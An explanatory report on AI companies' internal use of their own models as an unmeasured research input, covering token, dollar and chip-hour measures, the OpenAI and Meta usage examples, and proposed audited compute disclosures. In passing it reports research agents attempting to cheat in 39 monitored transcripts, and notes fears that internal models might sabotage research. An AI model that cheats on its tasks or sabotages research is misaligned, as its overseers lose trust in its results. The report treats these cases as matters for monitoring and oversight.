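# AI Companies' Use of Their Own Models as an Unmeasured Research Input

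## What AI companies' use of their own models is, and why data on AI progress miss it

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also use those models to help develop the next ones. Their employees have models write software and start, monitor and analyse experiments. The models use computing power and do work that people used to do, so their use is a research input, much like chips and staff. Most public data on AI progress cover chips, money and staff, but not the work the models do. Anyone who uses such data to explain why AI is improving, or why it is improving faster, is therefore missing one of the causes.

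### One research run, step by step

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which a small research team handed most of a project to models. The project aimed to train faults, such as deception or giving in to whatever the user already believes, out of small language models. The researchers picked the fault, the tests and the rules, and agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the problem for up to 48 hours.

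Four agents began by searching the literature and writing a shared survey of it. Five others then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web again, chose a method, and wrote a short paper and the code for it. Up to this point, the project had mainly consumed text passing in and out of Claude. Before the code ran, another copy of Claude checked it for forbidden shortcuts and a further copy compared it with the paper, which took more text. The agent needed an AI chip for its experiment only after these checks, when it trained the small model on one Nvidia H200 for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, using a language model as the judge on some tests. The agent read the scores, shared them with the others, and started again.

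Running one agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would therefore use about $960 worth of Claude, less than the pay for six and a half hours of a researcher's time. Chip time would cost extra. On all seven faults for which experienced researchers also proposed a fix, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

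Language models read and write text in small chunks called *tokens*, and companies count and bill model use in tokens. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce output. A *coding agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a software or research task in many steps, with limited human direction. *Internal inference* is all the inference a company runs for itself and not for customers. *Staff agent use* is the part of internal inference in which employees have models do coding or research work, and it is the input missing from data on AI progress.

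*R&D compute* is all the computing power a company uses to develop models, as opposed to serving customers. *Experiment compute* is the part of R&D compute that runs experiments and tests of new ideas. In the example, the half-hours on the H200 are experiment compute and the $4 an hour is staff agent use. Most internal inference is part of R&D compute, but a company lawyer's use of the model to summarise a contract is not, because it isn't model development.

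An agent's tokens and the experiments it launches both use AI chips, but they do different things. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts, treats the agent's inference budget as separate from the computing power for the experiments. *TasteVal* ran Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 as the researcher at three levels of reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting where the model had to keep generating text, up to at least 200,000 tokens, while it waited for an experiment to finish. The more tokens the model used, the larger the gains in computing efficiency that its research produced. In the fourth setting, it often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in. Four settings of a single model are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that extra reasoning can make up for some shortage of experiment compute, which a single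 figure for total compute would not show.

Published costs often combine spending on AI agents with spending on the models they train. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work for a combined 800 hours on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000 "in tokens and model training expenses", or $22 per agent-hour. That total is useful for deciding whether to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't separate the cost of the agents from the cost of training the models.

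### Where staff agent use ends

Companies also run their models in-house to test what they can do and how they behave (evaluations), to generate text for training other models, and to check other models' transcripts for misbehaviour. All of these uses are internal inference, but in principle the model's role in them differs from its role in staff agent use. A model being evaluated is the object of study, and a model generating training text is producing raw material. In staff agent use, the model does work that an engineer or researcher would otherwise do, or would like to have done.

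*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that companies break down their computing use into training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and serving customers. Its "internal inference" covers uses such as coding and research agents, so it is narrower than the term as defined above and close to staff agent use. Readers comparing figures from different sources need to check which definition each one uses.

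In practice the border is blurred, as Anthropic's experiments show. To catch cheating in the project on faulty models, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 go through about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. This was safety monitoring, but it was also checking that a researcher would otherwise have had to do by hand, if anyone had done it at all. In another part of the project, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying over 50 ways to fix the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The winning fix was a set of just over 2,000 training examples, so those 60 hours could reasonably be counted as either research or making training data.

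Tokens can also change category after they are generated. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents' logs, which record every dead end, are useful training data for future agents. The same text then counts first as research work and later as training data. Agents also start other agents and launch evaluations that may use far more inference than the agents themselves. An accounting system that sorts jobs by who started them will put all of this inference under staff agent use, while one that sorts by type of job will put much of it elsewhere.

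The definition is also loose about whose use counts. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use agents, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI adds that its figures cover most agent use but not all, because the tools keep changing. Measurement is still possible, because the core of staff agent use, an employee telling an agent to write or debug code, is clear enough. But a company's total depends on which borderline cases it counts, so it may not be comparable with another company's.

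### Why the input goes unrecorded

Much of what outsiders know about a company's inputs comes from transactions. If a drug company pays Anthropic for a month of coding agents, the payment appears in the drug company's costs and in Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic's own engineers run the same agents for the same month, there is no sale, so there is no price or invoice. The only trace is that some of the company's chips were in use.

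One way round this is to value the tokens at *list price*, the price an outside customer would pay, as OpenAI does. But list price differs from what the tokens cost the company, and an unreleased model may not have a list price, which matters because companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model only on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it.

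Headcount does not include AI companies' use of their own models, because agents are not employees. It is also a poor indirect sign of that use, and Chan and colleagues warn against counting on it to fall when a company hands work to agents. As long as some steps still need a person, such as setting the direction of the research, help from AI can make each person more valuable, and the company may keep hiring while agents take over more of the other work.

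Estimates of total computing power include AI companies' use of their own models but don't separate it from other uses. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the computing power available to the largest American developers and combines research, training and inference in one figure. The companies rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch often estimates their computing power from electrical capacity and spending, neither of which depends much on what the chips are doing. If OpenAI moved a tenth of its chips from experiments to coding agents tomorrow, such an estimate would barely change. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, but their bills don't show this use either, because they are charged for the use of chips regardless of what runs on them.

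The companies themselves probably know much more. They have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead, so Chan and colleagues expect them to track computing power closely and to struggle mainly with sorting it by use. The other obstacle is secrecy, because publishing a breakdown would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. Many leading developers had already stopped disclosing the compute behind their main training runs in 2024.

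So far, the law does little to change this. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all treat internal use as a source of danger, because a model might sabotage research or an employee might misuse it. Companies must explain how they manage these risks, but Delaney and colleagues find that companies keep wide discretion over what to report. The template Delaney and colleagues propose would include a company's spending on inference for AI research compared with what it pays its researchers. This is close to the missing figure, but the template is a recommendation and goes beyond what the law requires.

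### Attribution and the residual

*Attribution* means dividing observed AI progress, or a speed-up in it, among its causes. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast this year as last year. An analyst looks up how much faster the company's training compute grew and uses past experience to estimate how much of the improvement this explains. The analyst then does the same for experiment compute and the number of researchers. The *residual* is the improvement that these measured inputs do not explain. Economists have long explained national growth this way, attributing growth to machines and labour first and calling the remainder productivity.

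Deciding what the residual consists of is then a matter of judgement. For example, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be ahead of the trend on tests of agentic coding. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several possible reasons. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, which would fit with its costing about five times as much to use. Models might be picking up general skills that help on all such tests at once. Or AI might be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. The same test score supports different forecasts depending on the reason, because a one-off jump in training compute brings future progress forward and then stops, while help from AI could keep growing.

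The same reasoning now affects company policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up counts only if it is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying much the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined data on training compute and staffing, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot retrace most of these steps because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found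 most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Staff agent use is hard to classify in this procedure because it draws on the same stock of chips as experiments do but supplies something closer to labour. An analyst who has no figure for it may attribute its effects to the growing stock of chips or to more productive researchers, or may leave them in the residual and attribute them to better ideas. A version of this problem appears in OpenAI's own data. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 along with the use of coding agents, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, and the rise alone does not show which of the two was responsible.

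The first question is how much staff at the leading companies use agents, measured in tokens, money or hours. The second is how much useful work the agents do and how much human work it replaces. Usage alone doesn't show this, because an agent can use many tokens on a dead end. The third is what goes wrong when analysts leave this input out, and in particular whether they credit chips, people or ideas with what the agents contributed.

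## How the input could be measured

Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, published a bill in 2026 that is a useful test case for possible units of measurement. He created OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and joined OpenAI in February. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, his three-person team ran about 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the project for 30 days. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports, wrote fixes and checked for drops in performance. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, mainly to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI paid the $1,305,088.81 bill.

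OpenClaw is a tool that runs on top of models, so this work was not strictly model development. OpenAI treats the spending as research into how people build software when they don't have to limit their token use. But agents working on OpenAI's own training code would leave the same kinds of traces, and few public records contain so many of them for one project.

### Tokens

The most direct record of use is the token count. The software that counts customers' tokens for billing can also count employees' tokens. But the total depends heavily on how an agent works. A model does not remember earlier requests, so the agent's software resends the whole session at every step, as Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* explains.

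Suppose a session opens with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over n steps, the model takes in 10,000n + 500n(n − 1) tokens. For 100 steps, that is 5.95 million, although the finished session is only 110,000 tokens long. If the engineer splits the same job into two sessions of 50 steps each, the total falls by 42%, to 3.45 million.

Providers avoid most of the repeated processing by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. Text whose stored results can be reused is called *cached input*. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of how well chips serve coding agents, puts the cached portion above 95%. Steinberger's agents averaged about 79,000 tokens per request, which fits the same pattern of repeatedly resending long sessions. If 95% of their tokens were cached input, about 573 billion of the 603 billion needed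 little new computation, and the remaining 30 billion accounted for most of the model's work. This split is a guess because the published bill does not separate tokens by type.

Output tokens, the ones a model writes, are a better guide to how much it has done, since they include its reasoning as well as its code. But a model set to reason at greater length will write more tokens on a task it could have finished with fewer. The extra tokens may be worth having, as they were for the model in *TasteVal*, but the count alone doesn't show whether they are. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so switching to a new model can change the total even if the text is the same.

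### Dollars at list price and dollars at cost

Multiplying the number of tokens of each type by that type's list price gives a total that weights the types more sensibly than a raw token count does. Providers generally charge several times as much for output as for fresh input, and much less for cached input, roughly in line with the computing power each type needs. Steinberger's average was $2.16 per million tokens.

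List prices also vary for reasons unrelated to the work. The $1.3 million included the premium for Fast Mode, a setting that makes Codex work faster but use credit at a higher rate. Steinberger said that without it the month would have cost about $300,000, or $0.50 per million tokens, which is 77% less for the same fixes.

Caching can have a similar effect. If fresh input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input a tenth of that, an agent with 95% of its input cached pays an average of about $0.73 per million. If a software change cuts the cached portion to 80%, the average rises to $1.40, and the input bill nearly doubles. A general price cut lowers the bill, so an analyst comparing two years should value each year's usage at the same prices.

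List prices are public, so an outsider who obtained a company's token counts, split by type and model, could work out their value without help from the company's accountants. For an unreleased model, the analyst would have to use the price of a similar one.

The cost of producing the tokens is mainly the rent or purchase of chips, plus electricity and buildings. A list price usually also includes a profit and a contribution towards training the next model. The production cost depends on accounting choices, such as how many years a company assumes its chips will last and whether it charges idle hours to the teams that reserved them. Only the company's finance staff can calculate it properly.

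The cost recorded in the accounts can also understate what the company gives up. When chips are scarce, a chip that runs an employee's agents can't serve a paying customer or run an experiment. If OpenAI could have sold the tokens Steinberger used, it gave up that revenue, and list price minus whatever discount a large customer would get is a better measure of the loss. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle overnight, it gave up little more than the cost of electricity.

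### Chips, running time and shares

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Companies know how many chip-hours they use because the software that assigns jobs to chips records the number. Steinberger's bill does not include it, but a test by the Belgian research institute imec allows a rough estimate. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) measured how many coding sessions a server with eight Nvidia chips could handle at once, using models that anyone can download. The server handled 24 sessions with GLM-5.2, and one with newer chips handled 16 with Kimi K3, so each agent took up between a third and a half of a chip. At that rate, 100 agents running non-stop for 30 days would use 24,000 to 36,000 chip-hours.

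The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. OpenAI has not said how large GPT-5.5 is, and it probably serves the model more efficiently than a test rig would. On the other hand, imec's agents were slow, with those using Kimi K3 taking roughly eight times as long as its comparison setup with Anthropic's Claude Code. To answer faster, providers usually have to put fewer users on each chip.

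Some analysts count FLOP instead, the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, it uses. If GPT-5.5 used 100 billion parameters per token, a figure chosen only for illustration, Steinberger's month of usage would come to 1.2 × 10²³ operations with no caching and 6 × 10²¹ with 95% of tokens cached. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from the share of tokens cached, which is not on the bill.

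A chip's arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how many agents it can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) argues for counting memory and the links between chips as well, since a chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same nominal computing power could therefore support about 77% more agent activity than a year earlier, so a company could expand its agents' work without increasing the FLOP its chips can perform.

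Agent running time is easier to picture. An *agent-workday* is one agent running for eight hours. If all 100 of Steinberger's agents ran non-stop, they ran for 72,000 hours, or 9,000 agent-workdays. Each sent a request every 34 seconds on average, so they were busy. Without Fast Mode, each agent would have cost about $4.20 an hour, close to the roughly $4 an hour for Chen and colleagues' research agents.

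Agent software logs record running time, but an hour of it can represent very different amounts of work. An agent may spend most of the hour waiting for a test to finish. It may also start ten helpers, which some logs record as ten more agents and others as part of the first. If a provider doubles the speed of its service, the same job takes half as many agent-workdays.

The last unit is the share of R&D compute that goes to staff agent use. If Steinberger's agents occupied 33 to 50 chips, they would use 0.03% to 0.05% of an R&D fleet of 100,000 chips. A thousand employees working as he did would use a third to a half of the fleet, leaving much less for experiments. A share shows this trade-off better than any other unit, but it is a bad measure of growth. If a company doubles its fleet from 100,000 chips to 200,000 and raises the number running agents from 10,000 to 16,000, the share falls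 from 10% to 8% even though agent use has grown by 60%.

Shares have the practical advantage that outsiders may be able to check them. A United Nations (2025) brief on verification lists the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. For now, only the companies know the split, since Epoch AI's estimates for the largest developers combine all uses.

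The table gives Steinberger's month in each unit.

| Unit | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 603 billion | The bill |
| List price with Fast Mode | $1,305,089 | The bill |
| List price without Fast Mode | About $300,000 | Steinberger's estimate |
| Cost | $96,000 to $144,000 | Chip-hours below, at an assumed $4 each |
| Chip-hours | 24,000 to 36,000 | imec's sessions per server, with other models |
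| FLOP | 6 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²³ | Assumes 100 billion parameters per token, with and without caching |
| Running time | 9,000 agent-workdays | Assumes 100 agents running non-stop |
| Share of R&D compute | 0.03% to 0.05% | Assumes an R&D fleet of 100,000 chips |

An analyst who wants to explain AI progress needs at least two of these figures. Chip-hours measure how much computing power the agents took from experiments, while output tokens and running time better approximate how much work the agents did. The ratio between the two kinds of figure changes as chips and software improve, so one can't be used to estimate the other for long.

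### What happened when Meta's staff competed on tokens

In early 2026 a Meta employee built an internal leaderboard of token use called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". According to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, about a hundred times as many as Steinberger's agents, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the news site The Information revealed it.

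Much of this use had little purpose. The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* adds that the people at the top were producing throwaway work, as their session records showed. The count still measured tokens accurately, but it had become a much worse guide to how much work people were handing to AI. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

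This can happen without formal rewards. Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta and Amazon had both dropped their internal tracking after employees had bots do useless tasks.

Switching from tokens to dollars would not help. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. An engineer can meet that target with Fast Mode alone. Chip-hours and running time also go up when someone leaves an agent running for no reason.

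Meta was apparently buying many of these tokens from Anthropic, and most of its employees do not develop models, so its total is weak evidence of how much staff at an AI company use agents. But the incentive exists at AI companies too. Munis reports that OpenAI also has a leaderboard, and that its heaviest user used 210 billion tokens in one week of March. If a company's count rises after it introduces a leaderboard, competition may explain some of the rise, so an analyst would want to know when the leaderboard started.

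Meta's total also shows how little an outsider can do with a token count that isn't split by type. The Pragmatic Engineer valued it at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens, and guessed that discounts might reduce that to just over $100 million. At $5 per million, the price Munis uses for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be about $300 million. Steinberger's average price gives $130 million, and his price without Fast Mode gives $30 million. The highest valuation is thirty times the lowest, and much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about cached input.

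### Two measures that companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has had. Two use data that companies should already have. One of these is how companies divide their compute, counted in FLOP, among uses ranging from training to serving customers. Chan and colleagues expect automation to increase internal inference, especially relative to inference for customers. The comparison matters because a growing company will probably use more of both even without automation.

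They rate this measure as moderately to highly feasible, but also as highly sensitive because of what it would reveal to competitors. They suggest sorting the jobs with one program that labels them as they reach the company's chips and another that labels the logs of internal agents. The measure has much the same limits as any share. A more efficient model needs less compute for the same activity, and customer demand or investor pressure can shift the balance between internal and external use. Two companies may also sort similar work differently.

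*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method for deciding which activities to count. The only public guidelines it identified came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

The other measure is the capital share of R&D spending:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending on labour, compute and everything else) × 100

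As AI takes over work from people, R&D spending should shift from salaries to computing power, so computing power's share of that spending could serve as a measure. Chan and colleagues consider this measure highly feasible, because companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes, and only moderately sensitive, because a single percentage reveals little about methods. But they warn that the share also rises when a company pays for a larger training run, when chips become more expensive or when staff waste computing power.

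The capital share can also miss changes in staff agent use. If a company moves $1 billion of computing power from experiments to coding agents, its capital share does not change, because both count as compute. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the share with the distribution of compute, which could reveal such a shift. Delaney and colleagues' reporting template includes a ratio of inference for AI research to researchers' pay, which would show the shift directly.

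The capital share also depends on whether the agents are valued at list price or at cost. Suppose each member of Steinberger's three-person team worked 160 hours in the month at $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues' project paid its researchers. Their pay would total $72,000. Counting only pay and agents, the capital share would be 95% at the price on the bill, 81% without Fast Mode, and 57% to 67% at the cost assumed in the table. The formula refers to compute *costs*, so the last range is the right one, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to calculate.

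Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both measures, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but nobody could tell from a total why one company had pulled ahead. To avoid regulation, companies might also understate how much they have automated, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to check the figures.

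### Audited disclosures

The idea of checking this input gained support in autumn 2026 as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also said it would have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

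In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a more detailed scheme called verified compute allocation disclosures, mainly to enforce limits on AI research. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company that promises to limit the share of its compute it uses to make models more capable could break the promise by using chips nobody was monitoring. The scheme's records would also be very useful for measuring research inputs.

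In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours and the type of chip. For internal inference, the log would also include the user's access key, the model, the number of tokens, any research jobs that the inference launched, and whether its output went into training. In most cases the company would also keep the transcript. If an agent started an experiment, the log would identify that agent.

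The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and use AI and human reviewers to classify each job by purpose. It would also estimate how much of its compute stood idle. Li's figures show that a newer chip can be worth more for running agents than its arithmetic speed suggests, so a conversion based on FLOP would understate the agents' share at a company that runs them on its newest chips. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders try other ratios.

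Next the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and likely errors. It would also describe about 30 randomly selected projects that it had classified as not advancing capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want the figures to go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later into financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability.

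Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland says the auditor would check that the compute it can see was used as the company reported, and that the company has no hidden compute. A company could still put jobs into the wrong category, deliberately or by mistake. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method would withstand strong pressure to cheat, but they believe extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% of all compute. That error would be tolerable for enforcing a broad limit, but it could be larger than all of the staff's agent use at a company whose agents took up 5% of its chips.

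The scheme would also need an extra line to show staff use of agents. Its "internal inference" category combines coding agents, evaluations and training rollouts, which are the attempts at a task that a model generates during training so that the company can score them and reinforce the good ones. Rollouts and evaluations can use a great deal of compute, so growth in the category would not show that employees were handing more work to agents. Dean and Larsen's example of a published report omits even this category. It divides a fictional company's compute into 64% for capabilities research, 21% for serving customers, 4% for other research, 4% for misuse screening and 7% idle, with coding agents included somewhere in the two research figures.

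Adding the line should not be hard, because the proposed log already contains the user, the model, the tokens and the jobs that each agent launched. The company would have to separate employees' agents from evaluations and rollouts before calculating totals. It would also need a rule for cases like Steinberger's, where an employee used the public service on a project outside the company's model development.

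Larsen and Dean (2026) write in a blog version of the proposal that they published it quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. Their scheme would also require much more of companies than Chan and colleagues' measures would, but a company could report its staff's agent use without adopting the rest of the scheme.

### What counts as capabilities work

The least settled part of the scheme is the line between work that makes models more capable and work that does not. Dean and Larsen count compute towards capabilities if it has any positive effect on them, even when the same work also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training itself, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit many edge cases, but they don't think the exact line matters much as long as a company can't make large gains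 in capabilities with compute that falls outside the definition.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the definition needs more care. They want it to cover enough work that doing less of it would substantially slow AI progress. Companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their projects, and experts should be able to apply it without much disagreement. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three criteria. But they would prefer to exempt some narrow kinds of safety research and product development, because this leaves companies compute for safety and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge about what models can do. They are willing to drop the exemptions if these prove too hard to judge.

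Coding agents make it harder to separate safety work from capabilities work. If an agent fixes a bug in software that the safety and training teams share, the fix counts as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's rule. An analyst trying to find out why models improved would want to count only part of the fix, or none of it if the training team never ran the buggy code.

A rule for limiting research has a different purpose from a measure of research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI progress, and they say their definition does not measure whether an activity improves capabilities. That makes sense for a limit, but it would exaggerate the input in a measurement. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. For agents, this could understate the input, because an agent that uses half a chip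 may be choosing the experiments that run on hundreds of others.

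## What usage logs from OpenAI and Anthropic show

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published, eleven days apart, data from their internal logs that included some of these figures. OpenAI reported how much its research staff use coding agents, in dollars and hours, and the tasks they use them for. Anthropic focused on how it supervises agents and divides its computing power, and revealed much less about how heavily its staff use them.

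### Dollars and hours at OpenAI

OpenAI ranked the members of its research organisation by agent use. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of inference a day and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, both at list price.

On OpenAI's chart, the median stays close to zero through February, reaches about $50 by April and $150 by June, and is still between $150 and $165 in July. It then climbs to about $600 in the second half of August, so three quarters of the year's rise came within a few weeks. Growth multiples that start in the winter mean little, because $5 and $10 are hard to tell apart on a chart that runs to $700, and starting from $5 gives twice the multiple.

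Older data from the same company offer a rough check on the low starting point. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) compares output tokens by department. Among active users in research, the median in June was 56 times the median in November 2025. At a constant price per token, $150 a day in June would mean less than $3 a day in November, which fits a line that starts near zero. Use also grew faster in research than in the other departments OpenAI lists. The median rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

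Part of that growth came from employees switching from ChatGPT to Codex. Until August 2025, the average OpenAI employee used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens and ChatGPT for nearly all the rest. By June 2026, Codex accounted for more than 85%. An agent like Codex usually writes far more text than a chatbot does for the same request, so the switch would have raised token counts even if employees' requests had stayed the same. But the switch can't explain much of the jump in July and August, because engineers had almost finished switching by June and research staff were already heavy users.

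OpenAI also compared the agents' total running time with the total time its research staff worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours, which is equivalent to about one agent per person running around the clock.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this figure as "more than three days of research output" for every day that the human researchers work. The figure doesn't support that description because, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, it measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful research they did.

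The cost of an agent-hour can vary widely. OpenAI did not publish average spending, but it must be at least $940 a day, which is what it would be if the bottom half of the staff used nothing, the next 40% used exactly $600 each and the top tenth used exactly $7,000 each. Over 24.8 agent-hours, that is about $38 per agent-hour. Steinberger's agents cost about $18 an hour with Fast Mode and $4.20 without it.

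The $38 figure assumes that OpenAI's dollars and hours cover the same people, which is likely but not certain. If they do, the price may be high because the research staff used more expensive models or faster settings, or because the bill includes tokens from helper agents whose hours OpenAI left out of the running time. OpenAI counts helpers when it reports how many agents a person runs at once, but it doesn't say whether it counts them in the running time. Whatever the reason, an hour of agent time in OpenAI's research organisation seems to involve much more computing than an hour in Steinberger's project, so analysts can't add the two as if they were the same unit.

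The 3.1 is also an average, and the heaviest users are far above it. Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on a given day in June, those at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours (7.5 agent-workdays) across several agents. Steinberger's three-person team would have reached 800 agent-hours per person per day if all 100 agents ran non-stop. A fairly small group could therefore account for much of the research organisation's total. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. The median running time would better show what a typical researcher does, but OpenAI published the median only for dollars.

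OpenAI's broad definition of "researcher" also affects the average, but it is unclear in which direction. Excluding project managers would raise the number of agent-workdays per human workday if they rarely use agents, while excluding infrastructure engineers would lower it if they are among the heaviest users. The definition matters less for the trend, unless the mix of staff changed a lot between February and August.

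The gaps in OpenAI's logs are more of a problem for the trend than for any single figure. If a team moves from an experimental tool that OpenAI doesn't log to one that it does, recorded use rises even though the team is doing the same work. The gaps probably make each figure too low, and if the logs became more complete during 2026, they also make use appear to have grown faster than it did.

### What the agents were doing

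To find out what the tokens were for, OpenAI sorted them with a taxonomy of AI research work that Epoch AI developed. Epoch AI took its inspiration from O*NET, a long-established American system for classifying occupations and their tasks. The taxonomy has six phases:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
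- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware and the serving of models
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, deployment and work from outside the company
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output.

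That last result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because planning takes few tokens. An agent can recommend one of two experiments in a paragraph, while the code for that experiment may take thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of these choices, planning might still be a tiny part of their output.

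Growth in monitoring, by contrast, could raise the agent-workday figure quickly without replacing much human work, because few companies would have paid a person to do this monitoring continuously. An agent that checks a training run every few minutes generates text and accumulates running time all night, much of it to report that nothing has gone wrong. The checks are still useful, since a run that fails at 2 a.m. can otherwise waste hours of expensive chip time.

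The best evidence that agents took over work from people concerns technical help. OpenAI found that the number of top-level posts per day fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Attendance also declined at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them, though Kahn reports that several did. This evidence is limited, but it shows that researchers ask for less human help, which token counts can't show.

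OpenAI also had an AI system review the sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally increased at several levels of difficulty. Comparing tasks of similar length is sensible because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which could hide the improvement in an overall average.

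However, the sample probably overstates how well the agents perform, because OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. In research, those tasks are often the interesting ones. It is usually easy to check whether a bug is gone, but it may not be clear for months whether an agent drew the right lesson from an ambiguous experiment. The success rates therefore apply mainly to the parts of research that resemble ordinary software engineering. The AI judge may also make mistakes, and if it accepted confident reports too readily, it would overstate success on the tasks that are hard to check.

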